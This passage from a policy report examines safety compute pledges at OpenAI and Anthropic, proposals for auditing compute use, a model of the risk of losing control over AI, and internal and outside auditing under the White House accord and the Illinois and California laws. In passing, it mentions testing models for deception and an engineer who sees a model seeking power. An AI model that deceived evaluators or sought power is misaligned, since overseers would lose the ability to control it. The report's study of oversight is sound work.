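Depending on the reading, the team would get 20, 80 or 800 units out of 4,000 over the four years, so the most generous reading gives it 40 times as much as the narrowest. The phrase "to date" counts against the most generous reading, but in 2023 at least one close reader took the announcement to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI then expected to have over the period.

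The pledge also did not say when in the four years OpenAI would deliver the compute. If OpenAI had delivered all 20 units of the narrowest version in the fourth year, they would have made up only 0.7 per cent of that year's compute. A company whose supply triples every year gives up a smaller share of its compute by waiting, but the team would have lost three years of experiments.

The New Yorker reported a share of 1 to 2 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent that the narrowest reading gives for the first year. On these invented numbers, OpenAI would have been behind on any reading that spread the compute evenly, and it closed the team before it could catch up.

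A fixed amount of compute protects a team from outright cuts. But if the compute needed to test new models triples each year, a team with 20 units a year can run only a ninth as many tests in the third year as in the first.

### Which compute to count

The value of a promised share depends on whether it covers all of a company's compute or only the part used for research and development. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's compute costs in 2025 were about $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving customers. A promise of 6 per cent would have been worth $246 million if it covered research and development alone, and $408 million if it covered both. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI worked from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year.

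Each total suits a different kind of safety work. A share of research and development compute makes sense for research on controlling more capable models, because that work has to keep up with capability research. Monitoring of models already in use has to grow with the number of customers. If a company moved chips from research to serving customers, a safety team promised a share of the research total would lose compute, perhaps just as monitoring became more important.

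Chips also differ in speed, so a promise should specify a share of processing capacity rather than a number of chips. If a safety team gets 20 per cent of a company's chips but its chips run at a third of the speed of the others, it has only about 8 per cent of the processing capacity. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on the company's oldest hardware.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6 per cent

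In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it uses its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much of its research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and evaluations.

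Some projects improve both a model's safety and its capabilities. When compute advanced both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work and therefore called its figures conservative, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Safety work used 6 per cent of Anthropic's research and development compute, and 12 per cent of the part that AI agents directed. For example, if agents directed a quarter of the compute and used 12 per cent of that quarter for safety, people must have used 4 per cent of the rest for safety to bring the overall share to 6 per cent. Some news reports presented the two figures as a range. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6 and 12 per cent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Neither figure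 is a share of all Anthropic's compute, and the safety work included much more than monitoring.

A single week may not be typical. If safety researchers use 60 units of compute every week and the company normally uses 1,000 for research and development, their share is 6 per cent. In a week when a large training run raises the total to 2,000, their share falls to 3 per cent, even though they still use 60 units. A company that publishes figures for only one week a year could also choose a week when the share was unusually high. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but an average over a quarter would show whether the week was typical.

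Compute is also a poor measure of effort. Infobae reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. One researcher might spend a month reading a model's written reasoning and use hardly any chips, while another could use thousands in an afternoon. So the 6 per cent figure doesn't show that Anthropic devotes 6 per cent of its research effort to safety, and a rise to 8 per cent might come from one compute-heavy experiment.

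Anthropic counted its own compute, and the result does not commit it to anything in later weeks. The company says that evaluators from several outside organisations will monitor measures of this kind. It also expects the numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down together. If the numbers do shift, outsiders will need a way to tell whether a company has changed its work or only how it classifies that work.

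### Logging and auditing every job

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check such figures. The method is mainly meant to verify a slowdown in which companies move compute from capability research to customers and other uses, but the same records could show whether a company had kept a promise to its safety teams.

Under their plan, a company would log all its compute use in a database, measured in hours on each type of chip. The entry for a research job would name its owner and point to its code, its data, and any further jobs and AI agents it started. Entries for running a model would name the model and, unless a customer's terms forbid keeping the data, include its inputs and outputs.

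The company would then convert the hours into a single unit, so that an hour on an old chip counted for less than an hour on a new one. People and AI systems would classify each job. Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which seems to have counted work as capability research only if it served capabilities at least as much as safety.

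Suppose a company uses 4 units of compute on work that only improves safety, 2 on work that mainly improves safety, and 3 on work that serves safety and other aims equally. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, 4 units would count as safety work. Under Anthropic's rule, presumably 6 would, and a generous company might claim all 9. With the same allocation, the company would therefore break a promise of "5 units for safety" under the strictest rule and keep it under the other two.

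The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and an account of any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects it had classed as having no effect on capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 5 per cent of the compute in that class belonged elsewhere, there would be a 79 per cent chance that the 30 included at least one misclassified project, though readers would still have to recognise it from the description.

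Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures in documents where false statements have consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that developers must publish under California's SB 53 law and moving later to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. A chief executive who could be liable for a false figure would have good reason to check it before signing, and an outside auditor would then verify it.

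In one invented example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research, 4 per cent for other research, 19 per cent to serve customers and 4 per cent to run monitors that look for misuse. Another 7 per cent is idle. The remaining 2 per cent also serves customers, but the company trains later models on the results. The research that doesn't improve capabilities uses 4 per cent of all compute but about 6 per cent of the compute for research and development, so the company could advertise either number.

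### How large an error matters

Dean and Larsen say that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get round it. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure.

An error of that size is tolerable for their purpose. In their example, a slowdown cuts capability research from 66 per cent of compute to 20 per cent, and an auditor who was wrong by six percentage points could still see the change. But if the error is six points of the company's total compute, it is larger than the 4 per cent that goes to other research in the example. An auditor might then confirm that a company had slowed down without being able to tell whether its safety researchers had gained or lost compute.

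A promise to a safety team is easier to audit in one respect, because the team knows how much compute it requested and received, and has reason to complain if the published figure is too high. Its records could support or contradict the company's. This helps only if the auditor can speak to the team without its managers present.

Some of the proposal's weaknesses do not depend on anyone lying. Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassified capability work and about compute that a company uses outside the systems it logs. Both can happen gradually once people know that the number matters, because they can decide each doubtful case in the way that suits them. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or staff could conceal work from the executives. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly that they are not misclassifying work or using unlogged compute elsewhere, so that a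 company that did either would be making a false statement.

### Who should give up the compute

Gan uses the economic model introduced in the previous section to compare customers and capability research as sources of extra compute for safety while AI systems are taking over AI research. In the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), this period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

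At full speed, this takes 18 months in Gan's baseline. The company starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. Half of safety learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when the company studies models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling safety research's share of compute only doubles the learning from it.

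The risk in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of it builds up with every month spent at a given level of capability, and part comes with each increase in capability, however fast the company makes it. Safety knowledge reduces both parts. Slowing capability research therefore allows more time to gain that knowledge, but it also adds months during which the first part builds up.

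In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose at most 11.5 per cent of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months. If only customers give up compute, and they do so at a constant rate, the safety share can rise from 5 to 14.8 per cent while the customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 per cent.

From that point, taking a little more from capability research reduces the risk by 25 per cent more than taking the same amount from customers. But each percentage point taken from research delays the end of development by about 0.11 months. How much the delay costs depends on whether the chips used for capability research could serve customers once that research ends.

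If all of the chips could serve customers, customers would end up with 95 per cent of the compute, and delay would cause a large loss of service. For each unit of lost service, taking compute from customers would then reduce Gan's measure of risk by 0.084, and taking it from capability research would reduce it by 0.062. If none of the chips could serve customers, delay would cause a much smaller loss, and the figure for capability research would rise to 0.111. The two sources reduce risk equally per unit of lost service when customers end up with 63.5 per cent of the compute.

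The answer also changes once capability research takes about 64 per cent of a company's compute, because a company that already spends most of its compute on research can give up a percentage point with less delay. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Not all of that is capability research, but Gan still concludes from the accounts that Anthropic would lose less by taking the compute from capability research, even if customers could use every freed chip.

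In Gan's results, it is also usually better to give safety a high share relative to customers at first and let it fall later, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk for the whole of the remaining period. If OpenAI's pledge meant a fixed amount of compute, safety's share would also have fallen, but almost to nothing. None of the rules Gan tests lets safety drop below its original 5 per cent.

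In the model, safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount, so a share is the natural thing to promise. That dependence is plausible for research that needs the largest models, but less so for work that researchers can do on small ones, where a fixed amount of compute might remain useful for years.

The model also assumes that everyone can see how the company uses its compute, that a regulator can enforce the division, and that the company has no aims of its own. Gan acknowledges that it is much easier to see how much compute a company uses than to tell safety research from capability research. The model can therefore help decide how large a share should be and who should give it up, but it assumes the honest accounting that Dean and Larsen are trying to make possible.

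### The case for a quarter

Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Applied to compute, that is close to promising safety a quarter of a company's total. If a company starts from Gan's baseline and takes the extra compute for safety from customers, capability research gets 50 per cent, safety 25 per cent and customers 25 per cent, which gives safety exactly a third of the compute used for research.

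Gan's formulas give a rough estimate of the effects of reserving a quarter of compute for safety. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 per cent speeds up safety learning by 36 per cent, and raising it to 25 per cent speeds it up by 62 per cent. But at 25 per cent, customers would lose about 25 per cent of their services during the period, more than twice the limit in Gan's main case. If the extra 20 points came from capability research instead, development would take about 21 months rather than 18.

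One argument for a share this large is that it would be easier to verify. An auditor whose figures might be wrong by six percentage points could confirm that a company was using about a quarter of its compute for safety, but could barely distinguish 4 per cent from nothing. A large share also leaves room for mistakes about which work matters.

The main objection is that safety teams might not be able to use that much compute. Anthropic's safety researchers used about 6 per cent of research and development compute in July, so a third would be more than five times that share. People have to design the experiments and interpret the results, and it takes time to recruit and train them. AI agents could help, but they could also use up the compute on unnecessary experiments. A company under pressure to reach its target would be tempted to reclassify product work as safety work, which would raise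 the published share without giving safety researchers any more compute.

A company that promises safety teams a fixed share of compute could avoid much of the waste by giving them priority on a quarter of its compute and letting others use whatever they did not want. Managers could then no longer refuse a request within that limit because a product needed the chips. The published share that safety teams used might stay at 6 or 8 per cent for years, so the company would also have to publish how much they requested. Otherwise outsiders could not tell whether the teams had few ideas or had learned not to ask.

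### Compute without authority

A company could keep a promise to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety and still have no independent overseer. Suppose the head of product chooses the safety projects and uses all of that compute to train models to follow customers' instructions more reliably. This may prevent accidents, and many definitions would count it as safety work, but it puts no check on the head of product's decisions. Another company might give its testers 1 per cent of its compute, let them choose their own tests and have them send the results to the board before every release. This second company would do far less safety research but have much stronger oversight.

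A promised share for safety as a whole can also leave managers free to punish testers. Suppose safety work gets 6 of every 100 units of compute, with alignment researchers using 5 and testers using 1. After an unwelcome report, managers could move half of the testers' unit to alignment research, and the company could still report that safety gets 6 per cent. In the earlier model of softening, the possible loss of half their resources puts the testers' threshold at 1.8, compared with 1.08 for a cut of 30 per cent, and the promise would not lower it.

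Testers therefore need their own guaranteed minimum of compute, which doesn't have to be a fixed share of the total. A company could promise enough to run every new model through 1,000 long tasks before release, as in the earlier example of a well-supplied team. The compute required would rise with the number and size of the models, as the testers' work does, and an outsider could check that the company kept its promise by counting the runs. Someone would still have to check that the tasks were worth running, and the testers are better placed to do that than the managers whose product they examine.

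Giving safety work more compute doesn't oblige executives to act on test results. Dean and Larsen's database would show that a test took place, who was responsible for it and which chips it used. An outsider would need a record of how executives made the release decision to learn whether the result affected it.

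## Internal and outside auditors of AI companies

A company's internal auditors could examine how executives decide to release a model and tell the board whether the test results affected the decision. Like the safety team, they are employees, but they answer to a different part of the company. An outside auditor may still depend on the company for fees and for permission to see the information an audit requires.

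### How internal audit handles its dependence

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) describes internal audit as a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance work. The team is separate from senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Most listed companies divide risk work into three "lines". The first line builds and sells the product and remains responsible for its risks. The second line, which might include a safety team, supports and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and takes no part in running the business.

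The second and third lines report different things to the board. A chief risk officer, in the second line, might report that a model is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, and the head of internal audit, in the third, would report whether the method behind that estimate is sound.

Internal auditors depend on their employer, so the board decides the matters that managers could otherwise use to put pressure on them. The current Global Internal Audit Standards, which the profession's world body, the Institute of Internal Auditors, brought into force in January 2025, require the head of internal audit to seek the board's approval for the budget. The head must also tell the board what a shortage of money or staff would prevent the auditors from doing. Under the standards, the board authorises the head's appointment and removal, and has at least a say in the head's pay.

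*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that auditors should also have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need. The board approves the audit plan, which is based on a risk assessment that the auditors must repeat at least once a year.

In the earlier model of softening, this arrangement helps to the extent that the board refuses managers' requests. Suppose managers ask for a 30 per cent cut after half of all harsh reports and a tenth of softened ones, and the board grants 60 per cent of these requests. The chance of a cut is then 30 per cent after a harsh report and 6 per cent after a softened one, and the threshold for softening falls from 1.08 to about 0.65. If the board grants every request, the threshold stays at 1.08, even though the board has approved every budget.

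### When the board depends on managers

Non-executive directors work part-time, and Schuett notes that they rely on executives for information. If the finance chief tells them the audit team is too large, the only person they can ask for a second opinion may be the head of that team, who has an obvious interest in the answer.

OpenAI's 2023 board dispute suggests that directors can lack power as well as information. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and lied to them, though Schuett treats these reports with caution. Some of them had to resign after he returned. Schuett doesn't claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome, but directors who could not keep their own seats in a conflict with the chief executive could hardly have protected an auditor's budget in one.

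Anthropic has tried to make some of its directors less dependent on its executives by giving a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect and remove them. This would help an internal auditor most if those directors sat on the committee that approves the audit budget.

Managers can also weaken auditors whom the board has funded generously, by answering questions slowly or pressing the auditors to finish before a planned release. Schuett lists prompt answers, enough time, and support from senior managers among the conditions for a good audit, and a board cannot secure all of these by approving a budget. He calls independence from management a constant challenge for every internal audit team, and recommends outside auditors as a complement.

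### The case for internal audit at AI developers

When Schuett wrote, none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function, though he relied on public information and allowed that some might have had one under another name. Google and Meta belong to listed groups, where internal audit is standard, so they presumably had staff checking accounts and legal compliance. Those staff would not necessarily have examined how the companies tested their AI models.

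Since then, both companies have promised something closer to what Schuett wanted. In the White House accord of September 2026, they and four other companies agreed to "empower an internal team" to ensure that their safety controls work, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An internal audit department would fit that description, but a team that reports to the head of product might too.

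Schuett mainly argues that a developer's own tests can mislead its board. The people who build a model often also test it during development, and because they want to release it, they may unknowingly play down worrying results. The company may also never test for some dangerous capability. An internal auditor could check how the company chooses its tests, attend the meetings where staff discuss the results, and challenge convenient interpretations.

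The same problem affects promises to pause. Several developers have committed to stop developing or releasing a model if their safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. A pause would be very expensive, so the staff involved have a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. An auditor with nothing to gain from the release could check that conclusion.

Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, and an internal auditor might too. For an auditor with $2 million in shares, a delay that lowered the share price by 2 per cent would cost $40,000. The board's control of the audit budget would not remove this conflict of interest, so the board would also have to decide whether to pay its auditors in shares.

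Internal audit could also give whistleblowers a place to report concerns. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and whose research lead threatens to fire anyone who objects. The engineer could tell the internal auditors, who could take the matter to the board without any confidential information leaving the company. For the engineer to do so, they would have to believe that the auditors were safe from the research lead's superiors.

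The most obvious drawback is delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks an internal auditor could plausibly have found flaws that took weeks or months more to fix. He argues that such a delay can also benefit the company. Google's owner, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value, or 9 per cent, after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. However, unlike Bard's mistakes, the flaws an auditor looks for might stay hidden for years after release, which gives managers less reason to welcome the delay.

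Studies in other industries link internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher profits. They are weak evidence that internal audit would help an AI developer, because well-run companies may be more willing to pay for good auditors. AI developers would also struggle to hire internal auditors, since few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing.

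### What to audit, and with whose staff

Gomez and colleagues say an internal audit team can work at three levels. It can examine a model's behaviour, the systems around the model (such as security and monitoring), or how the company makes decisions. Examining models is the most expensive because it requires scarce specialists and repeated tests, and the results go out of date quickly. Examining decisions costs the least because auditors mostly read documents and interview people.

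A budget cut would probably push an audit team away from examining models and towards reviewing paperwork. The team could still complete every audit on its reduced plan, but might miss technical failures. Before its 2017 breach, the credit reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it had not fixed known weaknesses in its software, and attackers exploited them.

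The company must also decide whether to employ the auditors or hire them from outside. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing the team. The last column of the table is this report's addition, inferred from the means of control described in earlier sections.

| Staffing | Main advantages | Main weaknesses | How managers could apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Auditors know the company well, and secrets stay inside it | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework | Through careers, pay and shares |
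| Internal head with outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with outside expertise | Harder to coordinate; responsibility can become unclear | By cutting the money for specialists |
| Outsourced | Quick to set up; looks more independent | Auditors know less about the company and need secrets sent outside | By not renewing the contract |

They favour an internal head who can bring in outside specialists. A company can also change the arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later combined its own staff with outsiders, and by 2024 had moved most of the work in-house.

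An outsourced team may look more independent than it is. An internal auditor who upsets managers can appeal to the board and may have legal protection against dismissal, but a company can let an outside firm's contract expire without giving a reason. The firm may also hope to sell the company consulting services. So the board needs to control the contract as well as the budget.

High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year. Major AI models were coming out about every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so a developer releasing models at that pace would release about three between yearly audits. An audit team could respond to unexpected events with faster reviews of six to eight weeks, but only if it had staff to spare. If the yearly plan occupied everyone, the team would have to ask for more people or cancel another audit.

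An audit also depends on what the auditors are allowed to see. Boeing had written procedures for building its 737 MAX aircraft, but audits of the work itself found that staff systematically failed to follow them. A team that sees only policies can tell the board that a control exists, but not whether it works. If managers refuse access to a model, the auditors should say that they can give only limited assurance and explain what they could not check, so that the board has to deal with the refusal.

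### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a reason to set up internal audit but does not require it. Companies sign the code voluntarily, and the EU presumes that those that follow it comply with its AI Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers had signed by January 2026, but that Meta and the Chinese developers had not.

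The code's eighth commitment requires signatories to define and document who is responsible for assessing whether they adequately manage "systemic" risks, meaning those large enough to affect society as a whole. The board or an equivalent body must receive the results. A company may assign this assessment to internal auditors, an outside firm or both.

The commitment also requires the company's governing body to oversee whether the people responsible get staff, money, information and compute appropriate to the risks. Suppose an audit team asks for 1,000 chips to repeat a dangerous-capability test and managers offer 200. The company's own board must then judge whether 200 is appropriate, and the code sets no figure to compare it with.

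The code also requires signatories to get independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. A shortage of assessors could therefore excuse a company from this requirement, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI.

### How outsiders come to depend on a company

The most familiar way an outside evaluator depends on an AI company is through its fee. An evaluator with four clients that each pay $1 million loses a quarter of its income if one leaves. A company can agree by contract to pay the same fee whatever the evaluator finds, but Brundage and colleagues point out that the evaluator may still fear losing future work or access.

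Future work from a client can matter much more to an evaluator than the present fee. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of one unit a year from a client, values each year's profit at 90 per cent of the previous year's, and thinks a harsh report makes losing the client 40 percentage points more likely. If it expects only one more audit, a harsh report costs it 0.36 units in expected profit. If it expects the audits to continue indefinitely, the cost is 3.6 units. A long relationship therefore gives the evaluator more to lose from a harsh report, though it also helps the evaluator understand the company.

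A company can also support an evaluator without paying a fee, by providing free use of its models or compute credits for running tests. Credits have a cash value, so an evaluator with other donors could replace them, but they may not appear in its accounts as income from the company. If one company pays $1 million of an evaluator's $10 million revenue, it supplies 10 per cent. If it also provides $2 million in credits, its share of the evaluator's total support is 25 per cent.

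Donor funding cannot give an evaluator access to unreleased models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, needed OpenAI's permission to read the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI granted access for a limited time and restricted how much Apollo could request. These limits may have been a sensible precaution, but a company that controls access can stop important work without cutting the evaluator's income.

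Developers usually take part in these evaluations voluntarily and negotiate the terms in confidential contracts. Sometimes outsiders don't learn who carried out the evaluation. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding may therefore lose access to the next model, and outsiders may never know it had access to earlier ones. Brundage and colleagues say evaluators may face implicit pressure to avoid such findings, though they don't cite an example.

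### Who pays the evaluators

According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations that assess AI generally get their money from a mix of charitable donors and AI companies. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and compute credits. This policy removes the pressure that comes with fees, but METR still needs developers' cooperation and its donors' support.

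The main non-profits are small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its US counterpart had far less.

A government institute does not need a developer's money, so it is less vulnerable to the developer than a private auditor is. But the institute answers to a government that may also want AI companies to invest in the country, and ministers could cut its budget after an unwelcome report. It also has to stay on good terms with developers unless the law requires them to provide their models.

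These organisations therefore depend on different people for money but often on the same few companies for access. If several of them examined a model and all needed its developer's permission, agreement between their reports would be less reassuring than it looked. The agreement would be more convincing if at least one of them had a legal right to examine the model.

### Limits on revenue and other proposed rules

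Brundage and colleagues propose a profession of independent AI auditors. They do not consider internal audit independent enough to reassure outsiders on its own. The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, organisations that the proposal would affect, although contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

The paper recommends that an audit firm not depend on any one client for a "material" part of its revenue. In other fields, the limit is typically 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's yearly fees. The paper doesn't choose a figure for AI, because a low limit might be impractical with so few frontier developers.

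A firm that audited all six companies that signed the White House accord, charged them equally and did nothing else would get almost 17 per cent of its revenue from each, which is above the higher limit of 15 per cent. To bring each company down to 15 per cent, the firm would need to earn 10 per cent of its revenue elsewhere. To reach 10 per cent, it would need to earn 40 per cent elsewhere. It could do this by auditing smaller AI companies or banks, but it might then have fewer specialists in frontier AI.

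A revenue limit would also not cover the free access and compute credits described above. Counting credits at their market price would solve part of the problem, but access to an unreleased model has no obvious price.

The paper also proposes that a lead auditor own no shares directly in the company under audit. People should wait before moving between developers and audit firms, although the paper would let recent employees help with narrow technical tasks because experts are scarce. Audit firms should keep auditing separate from consulting and disclose their financial ties. Standard contracts should make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

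The paper calls for urgent research into alternatives to fees from the audited company, with progress by the end of 2026. It suggests that insurers or business customers could pay the auditors, or that the money could come from an industry levy or a pool run by a regulator. It does not recommend any one of these options, because there is little evidence about them beyond a few studies such as the Gujarat experiment.

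Insurers have a good reason to assess risks accurately, because they lose money if they underestimate them, but their losses are limited. If a policy pays at most $500 million and an AI disaster causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1 per cent of the cost. It would want a good estimate of how often ordinary accidents happen, but would have much less reason to pay for a search for rare catastrophes. An AI company could also switch insurers if its current one hired an unusually demanding auditor.

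### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to embed outside evaluators in the company. Because they are there continuously, they might notice if managers cut the compute for a test halfway through, which a yearly auditor could easily miss. But the company can also make their work difficult at any time, for example by leaving them out of a meeting.

How well this works will depend on who chooses, pays and can remove the evaluators. If Anthropic chose the evaluator, it could avoid people with a reputation for being difficult. It would have less control if an outside organisation chose the evaluator and an independent fund paid the salary. Anthropic could then remove a troublesome evaluator only by asking the organisation for a replacement or ending the arrangement, and the organisation could make either public.

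### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Under the accord, each company monitors its models, and both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement, receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

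This resembles ordinary internal and external auditing, and the auditors can report to the committee, which is above the managers. But the description of the four layers quoted in The Western Journal does not cover who chooses, pays or can dismiss the outside auditor, or who sets the internal team's budget. With the agreement of the company's board, the committee could take on the powers over hiring and fees that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives audit committees.

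The accord also does not create a common government-appointed auditor or require a particular testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet and develop standards together. Shared standards could make their audits easier to compare, but the companies being audited would help decide what counts as a good audit.

Two companies could therefore both keep the promise and have very different oversight. One might let its board committee hire an auditor for three years, guarantee the fee and give the auditor any model it asked for. The other might let its chief executive hire a firm for one month and decide day by day what the firm could see. The public would need to know these terms to judge the auditors' reports, but the accord's quoted wording doesn't require companies to publish the terms.

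### Yearly audits in Illinois

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 on 29 May 2026, and the bill has since become law. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large frontier developers must "retain" an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated technical expertise in AI safety, and assesses whether the developer obeys the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure that it does.

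A compulsory audit reduces a developer's power over its auditors, even though the developer still hires them. A company that dislikes its evaluator can go without one under a voluntary arrangement, but in Illinois it will have to find a replacement. Evaluators as a group can then count on having work, so a firm that loses a client for its candour may be able to win another. However, a developer can still drop any single firm and look for a more lenient one.

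The law forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This presumably covers shares and similar stakes but can hardly include the audit fee, or no developer could pay an auditor. If so, an auditor that gets 60 per cent of its revenue from one developer might comply, even though that percentage is far above the limits that other professions use.

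The developer must also publish a "high-level summary" of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. This makes a very bad result harder to hide, and a sudden change of auditor after such a result would attract attention. But a summary may leave out milder criticism. If the auditor wrote that the company's monitoring was "adequate, but with too few staff to review alerts at weekends", readers might see only "adequate".

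### California's approved verifiers

California will approve auditors but will not require companies to use them. Its SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January. A California State Senate press release describes it as a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI systems. According to the legislature's summary, given in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must act on selecting and regulating these organisations by 2028. Each organisation must then report yearly to the agency and the legislature.

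The state's approval could stop a company from presenting an unqualified or friendly firm as an independent verifier. But companies can still decide whether to hire a verifier at all, so a firm known to be strict might get no clients even with the state's approval.

An early version of the bill gave companies a stronger reason to take part. If a state-approved private body had certified a model and someone sued its developer over injury or damage, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. This would have made certificates valuable and given developers a reason to choose lenient certifiers. The same version required rules on certifiers' conflicts of interest. The summary of the final law does not mention the presumption. Without it, developers lose one of the main reasons to want a certificate, and so have less reason to look for a lenient certifier.

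Later versions of SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the commission would have developed procedures for suspending or ending an AI auditor's registration. At that stage, SB 813 would have taken effect only if a companion bill, AB 1405, also became law. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. The final summary of SB 813 drops the commission and the link to AB 1405, and leaves the Government Operations Agency in charge.

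How the agency uses its power to approve verifiers could matter more than who pays them. Suppose a verifier has ten clients that pay equal fees, and a harsh report makes it 40 percentage points more likely to lose one of them. By reporting candidly, it then loses an average of 0.4 clients. If the agency discovers a dishonestly mild report and withdraws its approval, the verifier loses all ten. The verifier would therefore expect to lose more clients by being dishonest than by being candid as long as the chance of discovery was above 4 per cent. To catch dishonest reports that often, the agency would need staff who could repeat some of the tests, and access to the models tested.
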